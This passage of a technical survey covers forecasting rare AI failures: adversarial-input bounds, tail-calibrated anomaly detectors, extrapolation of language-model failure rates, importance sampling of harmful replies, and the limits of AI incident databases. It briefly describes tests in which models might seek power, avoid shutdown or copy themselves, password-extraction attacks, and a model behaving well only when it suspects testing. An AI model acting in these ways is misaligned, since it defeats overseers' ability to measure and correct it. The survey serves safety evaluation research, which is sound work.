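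Let K be the furthest the representation can move per unit of change in the image. If the representations of the two classes are at least 0.9 apart and SPADE accepts distances up to 0.5, an altered image's representation must move at least 0.4 to be accepted as the other class. With K = 10, the attacker has to change the image by at least 0.04. By the theorem, if τ is the chosen false-alarm rate, then with probability at least 1 − τ, either SPADE rejects the altered image or the change exceeds this bound.

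The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- K must be finite and known. For a deep network it is hard to calculate, and estimates from random samples can be far too low, as CLEVER's failures showed.
- The classes must be far enough apart for the bound to be positive. Atienza and colleagues report that it was positive in their experiments.
- The fitted tails must be accurate, although the theorem treats them as known.
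- The distance between classes must refer to the closest pair of images. The paper describes it this way, but its formula gives the distance between one random pair. If each of 1,000 independent images has a 1% chance of being too close, at least one almost certainly is.

The attacker also chooses which image to alter, so a probability that holds for a random image may not hold for the chosen one. In tests on CIFAR-10, a threshold that caught 95% of adversarial images also rejected about 54% of genuine ones.

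The theorem does not cover all unfamiliar inputs. A photograph of a new kind of object is not a small alteration of any training image, so the bound does not guarantee that SPADE will reject it.

### Controlled false alarms, unknown misses

The strongest case for these methods is that they let a developer choose the false-alarm rate. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) tested this on seven public data sets. For each one, Asadi modelled the normal data as a mixture of Gaussians, scored inputs by how improbable they were under the model, and used a GPD to set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. The table gives the measured false-alarm rates on new normal data and the share of anomalies detected.

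| Data set | Features | False alarms, target 1% | Detected | False alarms, target 0.1% | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 100% | 0.01% | 100% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06% | 68% | 0.07% | 67% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 34% | 0.16% | 20% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 99% | 0.09% | 96% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 19% | 0.16% | 1% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 61% | 0.38% | 51% |
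| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 15% | 1.21% | 1% |

With up to 16 features, the false-alarm rate was within 15% of the 1% target. With 64 features, it was four times the 1% target and 12 times the 0.1% target. Asadi attributes this to the difficulty of modelling densities in many dimensions. Setting the thresholds from training scores probably also contributes, and a developer could avoid that part of the error by fitting the tail to scores from held-out data.

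These rates also depend on familiar inputs staying the same. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but may get a much higher score than a sharp one. When Zhang and colleagues added altered images of known classes to their tests, every method performed considerably worse.

The detection rates do not follow this pattern. At the 1% target, the detector caught every anomaly in KDD-http but only 19% in Pendigits, although the two datasets had nearly the same false-alarm rate. Pendigits still had an AUROC of 96.9%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide poor detection at the strict ones that developers want.

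A better tail fit could not have predicted this difference. The miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that score below the threshold, depends on the distribution of their scores, but the GPD describes only the scores of familiar inputs. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. A well-calibrated 1% threshold will produce about 10,000 false alarms. With roughly the same fitted tail and the same threshold, the detector would miss none of the unfamiliar inputs if they resemble the KDD-http anomalies, but about 810 if they resemble those in Pendigits, in which case fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

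Bendale and Boult acknowledge the same limit, writing that an absolute threshold is hard to calibrate "because it depends on the unknown unknowns". A developer can measure the miss rate on a collection of unfamiliar inputs, but the result applies only to similar inputs. For the ImageNet-1K network, OpenMax's AUROC was 89.3% on one group of unfamiliar images and 74.8% on the other.

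## Forecasting rare language model failures at deployment scale

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from a small test using each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one reply to that query shows a specified behaviour. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, p is 0.1%. A single test will almost certainly miss the failure, but a developer can still measure p.

An elicitation probability describes how readily a model misbehaves, not how much harm follows. Suppose users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

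- The worst-query risk is the largest of the n probabilities.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behaviour, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the worst-query risk is only 0.001%, but the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, is 63%.

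### The Gumbel-tail method

The method extrapolates from m evaluation queries to n deployment queries:

1. Estimate p for each evaluation query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair the i-th highest with log(i/m), the log of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative.
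5. Solve for the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed.)
6. Convert back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line means that ψ has an exponential tail, so the method fixes ξ at 0, the Gumbel case. It also means that −log p shrinks as a power of n. Jones and colleagues justify this by analogy with training, where a language model's log loss falls roughly as a power of the compute used. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is also a crude kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the power law plausible but does not prove it.

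The choice of scale matters here, as it did for other scores. On the original scale, an exponential tail for ψ puts the upper limit of p at exactly 1. If something in the model keeps p below 0.3 for every query, the forecasts will eventually be too high.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds these ten largest elicitation probabilities.

| Rank i | p | ψ | log(i/1,000) |
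|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −1.36 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 0.9% | −1.55 | −6.21 |
| 3 | 0.5% | −1.67 | −5.81 |
| 4 | 0.4% | −1.71 | −5.52 |
| 5 | 0.3% | −1.76 | −5.30 |
| 6 | 0.2% | −1.83 | −5.12 |
| 7 | 0.18% | −1.84 | −4.96 |
| 8 | 0.15% | −1.87 | −4.83 |
| 9 | 0.12% | −1.91 | −4.71 |
| 10 | 0.1% | −1.93 | −4.61 |

Least squares gives a = −4.11 and b = −12.57. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so ψ(n) = (11.51 − 12.57)/4.11 = −0.26, which converts to p = 27%. The same line gives 10% for 10,000 queries and 48% for a million. The estimated behaviour frequency, the share of queries with a p above 50%, is about one in 1.3 million.

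With only ten points, the forecast depends heavily on the largest one. If the worst query had a p of 1% instead of 2%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18%, and with a p of 5% it would be 52%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

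In a second group of tests, a model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job. In each question, one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

The baseline used a lognormal distribution for −log p, which makes ψ normal. The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

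| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, multiple choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by an average factor of at least 2,500. The average error was under two percentage points, so most of these errors concern tiny probabilities. The Gumbel-tail method's error fell from 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the lognormal method's error barely changed.

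A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, and the lognormal forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

The lognormal is a weak baseline, however. Jones and colleagues fitted it to all the scores, so the many ordinary queries determined its tail. The comparison shows that fitting the tail separately works better, but not that ξ = 0 is correct. Fitting a GPD with a free ξ would have tested that, and they leave checking the other extreme value distributions to future work.

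The measured sentence is also only one of many ways to give the same information. A more realistic test sampled at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and estimated p as the share of replies that contained a key term. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for reusing the largest p in the evaluation set. When p stayed below 50% in evaluation but exceeded it in deployment, the forecast predicted the rise above 50% in 75% of cases.

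This version needs about a million replies per topic, and sampling noise can create a false tail. If 1,000 queries each had a failure probability p of exactly 1% and received 100 replies, the highest observed share of failures would probably be 5% or 6%, and a line fitted to the top ten shares would wrongly predict even worse queries.

A developer can also use the forecasts to plan attacks on its own model. Jones and colleagues tested whether a developer with a fixed budget would find a worse query by using a cheap model to write many attacks or an expensive one to write fewer. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, while always choosing the option that won more often was right 54% of the time. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

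No test extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and evaluation and deployment queries always came from the same source. Extending the line in the worked example to a billion queries gives a worst-query risk of 87%, but that is a millionfold extrapolation. The tests also did not include attackers who change their queries after seeing the model's replies, as real attackers do.

### Why the method usually forecasts too high

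Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast error, meaning the forecast score minus the actual maximum, into parts:

error ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term arises even when the tail is perfectly exponential. The method fits the log ranks of the ten points to their scores and then inverts the line, even though the ranks are fixed and the scores are random. Random scatter in the scores flattens the fitted line, so after inversion the score rises too quickly with the number of queries. The table gives the resulting average error for ten points in units of the tail's scale σ, the amount by which the score rises when the number of queries grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

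| Deployment size divided by evaluation size | Average error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 |

From 10 to 1,000, each tenfold increase adds 0.73 to the error and 2.30 to the true score, so the forecast rises about 32% too fast on average. Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed the values in a million simulated trials. In the worked example, σ is about 0.24, and an error of 1.53σ would turn an actual worst-query risk of 15% into a forecast of 27%.

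This bias helps to explain why only 34% of the forecasts were too low. Jones and colleagues compare this with the 50% they expect from an unbiased method. But they forecast the level that one query in n exceeds, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the largest of n queries exceeds this level about 63% of the time. Even forecasts made from the exact tail would therefore be too low about 63% of the time, so the Gumbel-tail method is more cautious than the comparison with 50% suggests.

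The curvature term depends on whether the tail bends away from the line. If the tail falls faster than an exponential, as a normal tail does, the forecast is too high. If it falls more slowly, as a lognormal or power-law tail does, the forecast is too low, which can cancel part of the rank term. Using more than ten points changes the rank term and eventually reverses its sign, but the line then covers more of the tail, so it is exposed to more curvature.

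### When a failure mode is missing from the test

The occupancy term covers the earlier example, in which a dangerous type of query makes up one in 10,000 and a test of 1,000 queries will probably miss it. This term is the most dangerous because it makes forecasts too low without any sign in the evaluation data. The developer would have to evaluate about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one of that type.

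Including one dangerous query in the evaluation set does not make the forecast accurate either. Suppose the set in the worked example also contained one with p = 90%, which pushed the tenth-ranked query out of the fit. The forecast for 100,000 queries would jump from 27% to above 99.99%, because the line would be fitted to nine ordinary queries and one of a different kind. The forecast becomes stable again only when most of the ten highest-scoring queries are of the dangerous type.

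### Forecast errors on real conversations

In the WildChat forecasts described earlier, Schwarzer and Niekum extrapolated by a factor of ten, so the rank term alone predicts an average error of 0.79σ. They drew samples both with and without replacement.

| Score | Error with repeats | Error without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per token | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| Reply length | 1.85 | 0.96 |
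| Toxicity | 2.46 | 1.60 |
| Log-probability of a harmful first word | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Total log loss | −0.66 | not given |

The evidence that upper limits on the scores cause much of the excess is strongest for toxicity, where the error is well above 0.79 in both columns. It is weaker for reply length, whose error almost halves when repeats are excluded, although the paper puts this effect at about 25% at most. For the harmful first word, the total error is below what the rank term alone would produce. The case for an upper limit there depends on separating curvature from the remainder, and Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that the data do not determine this split well.

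Four of these scores measure ordinary properties of text, and none measures the probability of a serious failure. The results still show that a developer cannot assume every score has the same error.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the language model to make the forecast more accurate. Their training procedure repeatedly splits a pool of queries into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, fits the line to the evaluation set, and adjusts the model to reduce the line's squared error on the deployment set.

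Without further constraints, this can make a model worse. In one illustrative run, they gave a model a secret password and measured the chance that each prompt would make it reveal the password. Before training, the line forecast a worst-query risk of 35%, while the actual value was 93%. After training, both were about 98%. The forecast had become accurate because the model was now more likely to reveal the password. The main experiments therefore block any adjustment that would raise the risk on a query and penalise changes to the model's other behaviour.

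In the main password experiment, about 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer and the rest were milder attempts. The evaluation sets had 44 prompts and the deployment sets had 891. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in forecasting the largest leak probability for passwords not used in training.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | a factor of 57 | a factor of 1.8 |
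| Qwen3-8B | a factor of 12 | a factor of 9 |

For the smaller model, training reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. Ordinary training to keep the password secret reduced it less than 20-fold and changed the model's responses to everyday prompts over 100 times as much. Both methods reduced the largest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. For the larger model, the squared error fell 1.44-fold on average, with a standard error of 0.24 from only three runs, so the benefit is uncertain.

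They also trained a small program to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The squared forecast error fell 14-fold, about the same as with ordinary training. After a simple correction to the forecasts, it fell 52-fold, compared with 26-fold with ordinary training.

The attacks on the held-out passwords came from the same five families as in training, so the experiments show only that a developer can control a rare failure mode it already knows about. They leave open whether training on known modes makes an unknown one predictable, and the original forecast fails when the mode is unknown.

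### Sampling rare replies to one query

Instead of extrapolating, a developer can make rare outputs more common and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this idea, called importance sampling, to the replies to a single query. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, for example by weakening the pattern associated with refusing. They sample k replies from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's p as

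p ≈ (1/k) · Σ hᵢ · (probability of reply i under the original model)/(probability of reply i under the unsafe version)

where hᵢ is 1 if a judge model rates reply i as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 replies are harmful and the original model is, on average, 1/2,000 times as likely to produce each of them. The estimate is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply at all.

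Their direct tests on 313 harmful requests, without any special attack, show why such estimates are needed. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74%.

Importance sampling matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weaker for the rarest behaviours. When the probability of a harmful reply is one in 10,000, 10,000 replies contain only one harmful reply on average, and Angell and colleagues left out queries for which the direct count was zero. They also report individual estimates as low as five in a trillion, which are too small to check with any feasible count.

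The unsafe version must also produce every important kind of harmful reply, because the occupancy problem now applies to replies instead of queries. If the original model has a rare failure that the unsafe version almost never shows, a finite sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

A precise estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's probability of complying rose from about one in a million to 19% when the wording changed.

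They then used 30% of the rewrites, the evaluation set, to forecast the largest p among the other 70%, the deployment set. If a share s of queries has a p above some cut-off, the chance that at least one of n queries has a p above it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The forecasts matched the results closely, but the test was easy because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and a random split puts rewrites of the same request in both.

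Importance sampling can estimate the p that the Gumbel-tail method requires for each evaluation query, using fewer replies than direct counting. At 500 replies per query, 1,000 queries require 500,000 replies, instead of the ten million required for direct counting at 10,000 per query.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the prompt fixed but needs no unsafe version. It cuts a reply at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new reply, favouring those with an extreme value of a chosen property. Repeating this thousands of times produces a chain of increasingly unusual replies, and combining chains that favour extreme values to different degrees recovers the original probabilities.

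They demonstrate the method on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often it produces text that is very hard to read. They chose this model because they could generate millions of samples from it, and they warn that the method can require too much computation to be practical for large models.

### Sampling rare prompts

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the prompt instead. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are hidden. It builds 40-token prompts from random numbers, using a small language model's vocabulary, and scores each reply by its length or repetitiveness.

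RareTrap reaches rare events in stages. It tests 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. By making small random changes to these, it produces 900 new prompts that score at least as high as the lowest of the 100, and then repeats the process. Each completed stage multiplies the probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the length thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000 tokens. At the last stage, 33.5% of the prompts reached the target, so the estimate is

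0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 3.4 in 10,000

This took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such reply on average. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 prompts.

Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four cases, with five runs per case. In every case, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers limit their accuracy claims to the range of probabilities that these checks cover.

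The larger problem is that the probabilities apply to artificial prompts. Changing the small model that supplies the vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A developer can use them to compare models on the same prompts, but not to predict how often real users will receive a 20,000-token reply.

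### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Sampling methods have to produce examples of the failure, or at least near misses. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores how to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes one. One motivation is that an AI system with harmful aims might behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

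One way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is to describe the distribution of a network's internal activations at one layer, calculate the resulting distribution at the next layer, and continue to the output. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active for 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 0.01^20, or 10^(−40), which is too small to measure by sampling.

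But independence is a strong assumption. If the 20 features always occurred together, the probability would be 1%. The Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

The table compares the four alternatives to extrapolation.

| Source | What it estimates | Access and cost | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful reply to one query | Model weights, 500 to 1,000 replies per query | Agrees with direct counts down to about 1 in 10,000 |
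| Dorman and colleagues | Chance of an unusual reply to one prompt | Ability to restart a reply partway, long chains of samples | Demonstrated on a very small model |
| Eshra and colleagues | Share of artificial prompts that cause very long or repetitive replies | Replies only, 200 to 3,700 prompts | Agrees with direct sampling in four cases |
| Alignment Research Center | Chance of a catastrophic output over a distribution of inputs | Model weights, calculation instead of sampling | Had not beaten importance sampling |

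### Probability of a behaviour and severity of harm

None of these methods estimates the tail of the distribution of harm. Angell and colleagues have a judge grade replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, then count every reply graded 0.75 or higher as harmful, so a partly useful set of instructions counts the same as a complete one. Jones and colleagues record whether a reply contains certain information, regardless of what a user could do with it.

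RareTrap comes closest to a severity scale, because reply length varies continuously and long replies cost money to produce. However, Eshra and colleagues stop each reply just above the chosen threshold, so the test gives the chance of reaching 20,000 tokens but not the reply's full length. Length also measures computing cost, not injury or loss to the people affected.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the economic cost of a failure may have a heavier tail than the scores they tested. To forecast total harm, a developer would have to combine how often a behaviour occurs with the distribution of harm per occurrence. Sampling from the model can provide the frequency, but the distribution of harm has to come from records of what happened to people after real failures.

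## What AI incident records can and cannot show

Researchers commonly use three public records of real AI failures, and a fourth adds severity ratings to one of them.

The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. Contributors submit mostly news articles, usually because they happened to read about an incident, and editors decide which articles describe a distinct event (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). The incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

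AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on people to submit and review entries. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news. Software groups articles about the same event, and a language model sorts the groups into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to an incident, and unrelated news. A language model also assigns the severity label, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In September 2026 the OECD listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards.

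According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, all 1,600 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker come from the AI Incident Database, so the tracker is not a separate sample. A language model rates the severity of the incidents.

| Record | Size | Source of entries | Information on severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | About 1,600 incidents | Submitted articles, human editors | Label on 99 incidents |
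| AIAAIC | Over 4,500 reports | Submitted reports, human review | Types of harm |
| OECD monitor | Over 17,000 incidents and hazards | Automated news search | Label from a language model |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 incidents | AI Incident Database | Ratings from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm |

None of these fields records the size of a loss as a number. The AI Incident Database labels 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. Its definition of "severe" covers incidents in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so that label does not show whether anyone died.

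### RiskNet measures news coverage

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) fit a power law to the number of reports per AI incident. They used keywords and a language model to select 264,776 reports of specific incidents from about 683 million records, mostly news articles. They then grouped reports of the same event into 54,386 clusters. The average cluster has 4.87 reports, about 30% have only one, and the largest has 151. The tail of the cluster sizes looks roughly straight on a log-log plot, with a fitted exponent of about 2.53.

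The exponent describes the number of news reports per incident, so it measures attention rather than harm. Zhang and colleagues also interpret it this way. To convert it into an exponent for harm, an analyst would need to know how coverage grows with harm, which they do not estimate. If the number of reports grows as harm to the power θ, and coverage has a tail index of 2.53, then harm has a tail index of 2.53θ. That is about 1.3 if θ = 0.5, which implies an infinite variance, and about 5.1 if θ = 2, which implies a finite one.

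Even as a claim about coverage, the exponent of 2.53 lacks the usual support. Zhang and colleagues give no cut-off, goodness-of-fit test or comparison with a lognormal or any other distribution. They also don't specify whether 2.53 is a tail index or a density exponent. The plot beside it shows the survival function, which suggests a tail index, but the widely used method of Clauset and colleagues pairs the same kind of plot with a density exponent. For an unbounded power law, the variance is finite if 2.53 is the tail index, but infinite if it is the density exponent, because the tail index is then 1.53.

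The published counts suggest that neither power law continues to the end of the data. About 1,900 clusters (3.5%) have more than 20 reports. If a power law held above 20 reports, the largest cluster would typically have around 2,800 reports with a tail index of 1.53, or around 400 with a tail index of 2.53. The largest cluster actually has 151, so the tail is probably truncated, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest. If so, the variance is finite under either reading of the exponent.

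The truncation may come from the software rather than from the news coverage. For each report, the software retrieves the 150 reports with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar event details. A report can join a cluster only if the software has linked it to every report already there. For a heavily covered event, the two lists probably overlap a great deal, which would give each report at most about 150 possible partners and limit a cluster to about 151 reports. The largest observed cluster has exactly 151. This explanation is an inference. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the match, and two lists with no overlap would allow a cluster of 301.

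They set the limit at 150 because incidents in their training data rarely had more than 40 or 50 reports. But the training data contained about 6,700 reports, roughly a fortieth of the number they later grouped. If the most heavily covered stories exceed the limit, the software splits them into several clusters, which removes the large observations that a tail estimate depends on.

A looser rule causes the opposite problem. In early experiments, Zhang and colleagues merged reports through chains of links, so that A and C joined the same cluster if both were linked to B. This put more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole data set, into a single "incident", whereas the largest incident under the stricter rule has 151 reports.

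### The MIT severity ratings

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm, and for three pathways: direct, indirect and inferred. For their main analysis, Giudici and colleagues treated 0 as no recorded harm and the levels from 1 to 5 as ordered groups.

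The language model rated direct financial harm at 1 for 1,166 incidents and at 5, the top rating, for 10. These counts show that the model seldom gives the top rating, but not how large the ten losses were. The ratings are ordinal, so they have no tail index.

The study's main result is a ranking of the types of harm by "concentration", which Giudici and colleagues measure with an extension of the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality. Their index measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five levels. It is highest when all the incidents have the same rating, whichever rating that is. The ranking is therefore not evidence about tails, although people often also use "concentration" to describe heavy-tailed distributions, where a few incidents can account for most of the harm.

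Environmental harm ranked first, with an index of 0.4612, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* contains almost none of it. Only one incident in the tracker has a direct environmental rating above 1, the level for negligible harm. The paper's formula would give nearly the same index, 0.4619, if every incident had the same rating in all three pathways.

Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not by itself indicate greater severity, but they suggest that the leading categories may deserve closer examination when governments or companies set priorities. A second score in the same paper, which does account for the order of the levels, ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last for the direct pathway.

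The ratings are also noisy. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of 10 incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but this is a low standard. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports that in earlier spot-checks, about 20% of incidents may have had a rating one or two points away from a human's.

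Mistakes in severity ratings can inflate the count of the worst incidents when many more incidents belong at the level below. Suppose 100 incidents belong at level 4 and 10 at level 5, and one in ten at each level is mistakenly given the other rating. Ten incidents move up and one moves down, so level 5 has 19 incidents instead of 10.

Mylius writes that the scale has quantifiable criteria for each type of harm but no equivalence between types. If the financial levels correspond to fixed dollar ranges, they could be used to fit a tail, though ten incidents in the top range would leave the estimate very uncertain.

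### Seventy-five autonomous vehicle incidents

A narrower set of incidents should be easier to rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025.

| Severity | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 33 | 44% |
| Minor | 39 | 52% |
| Substantial | 3 | 4% |
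| Severe | 0 | 0% |

The ratings measure impact on national security, so the 96% of incidents rated negligible or minor can include serious harm of other kinds. The three substantial incidents are a case involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. Two well-known fatal crashes, one with Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and one with an Uber test car in 2018, were rated neither severe nor substantial, which places them below the allegations about Tesla's marketing.

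Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using an established scale for crash injuries instead. Even with better ratings, there would be few large incidents to study. The easiest test described earlier, showing that ξ is above 0 when its true value is 0.5, needs about 34 exceedances. Neither this study nor the one by Giudici and colleagues fits a tail to the size of the harm, and the ratings could not support such a fit.

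Autonomous vehicles allow a rare check on the database. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

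The two series need not match exactly, because the database also includes incidents in other states and incidents without a collision. But after Cruise's operations were suspended in October 2023, its collisions in the state record fell almost to zero, while the average number of incidents in the database rose slightly over the following six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise, which was not statistically significant, to a burst of media coverage. Someone using only the database could not have told that the collisions had nearly stopped.

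### How selective reporting changes the tail

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the harm and report it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as within its scope. The chances of passing each stage multiply, so if severe harms are slightly more likely to pass each one, they can be much more likely to end up in the database.

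If the chance of recording an incident of severity x rises like x^ρ, the apparent tail index falls from α to α − ρ. When incidents must pass several stages to be recorded, and the chance of passing each one rises with severity in this way, the exponents add. With ρ = 0.2 at each of the six stages, the total is 1.2, so a true α of 2.5 looks like 1.3.

More severe incidents are more likely to be recorded, but this bias disappears above the severity at which nearly every incident is recorded. That level may be fairly low for fatal crashes of driverless cars, because regulators investigate them, and far higher for fraud, because companies may prefer not to disclose their losses.

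Other omissions make the tail look too light. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where the press does not publish in English. The total harm could be large, but no single victim has the means to pursue it and no journalist reports it. Li and colleagues add that harms which build up over months or years seldom appear in the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, because both define an incident as a single event. If such harms are among the largest, the records omit part of the tail.

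An analyst cannot correct the estimate by a fixed amount, because the two kinds of omission push it in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases largely cancel when one compares two periods, and this also applies to changes in the tail index. If ρ stays at 1.2, a fall in the true α from 2.5 to 2.2 appears as a fall from 1.3 to 1.0. The size of the change is right, but both levels are wrong, and the level determines whether the mean and the variance are finite.

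The bias is also likely to change with news interests. The editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) write that deepfake scams remain prominent in reporting and "are therefore reflected in our ingestion trends". The OECD treats its monitor's data as a measure of media attention, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how shares of coverage shift between 14 themes.

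### When one event becomes several entries

The OECD monitor processes news in a four-day window, so articles about the same event that appear further apart may produce separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. An analyst who treated the 77 entries as independent would calculate a standard error about one fifth of the correct size.

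Duplicate entries also shift the estimate if severe events have more of them. The earlier example of the Hill estimator used losses of 100, 50, 30, 20 and 15 with a threshold of 10. The table shows how the estimate changes if the database records the largest loss in four entries, either repeating the full amount in each or dividing it among them.

| Treatment of the loss of 100 | k | ξ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
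| One entry of 100 | 5 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| Four entries of 100 | 8 | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| Four entries of 25 | 8 | 0.93 | 1.07 |

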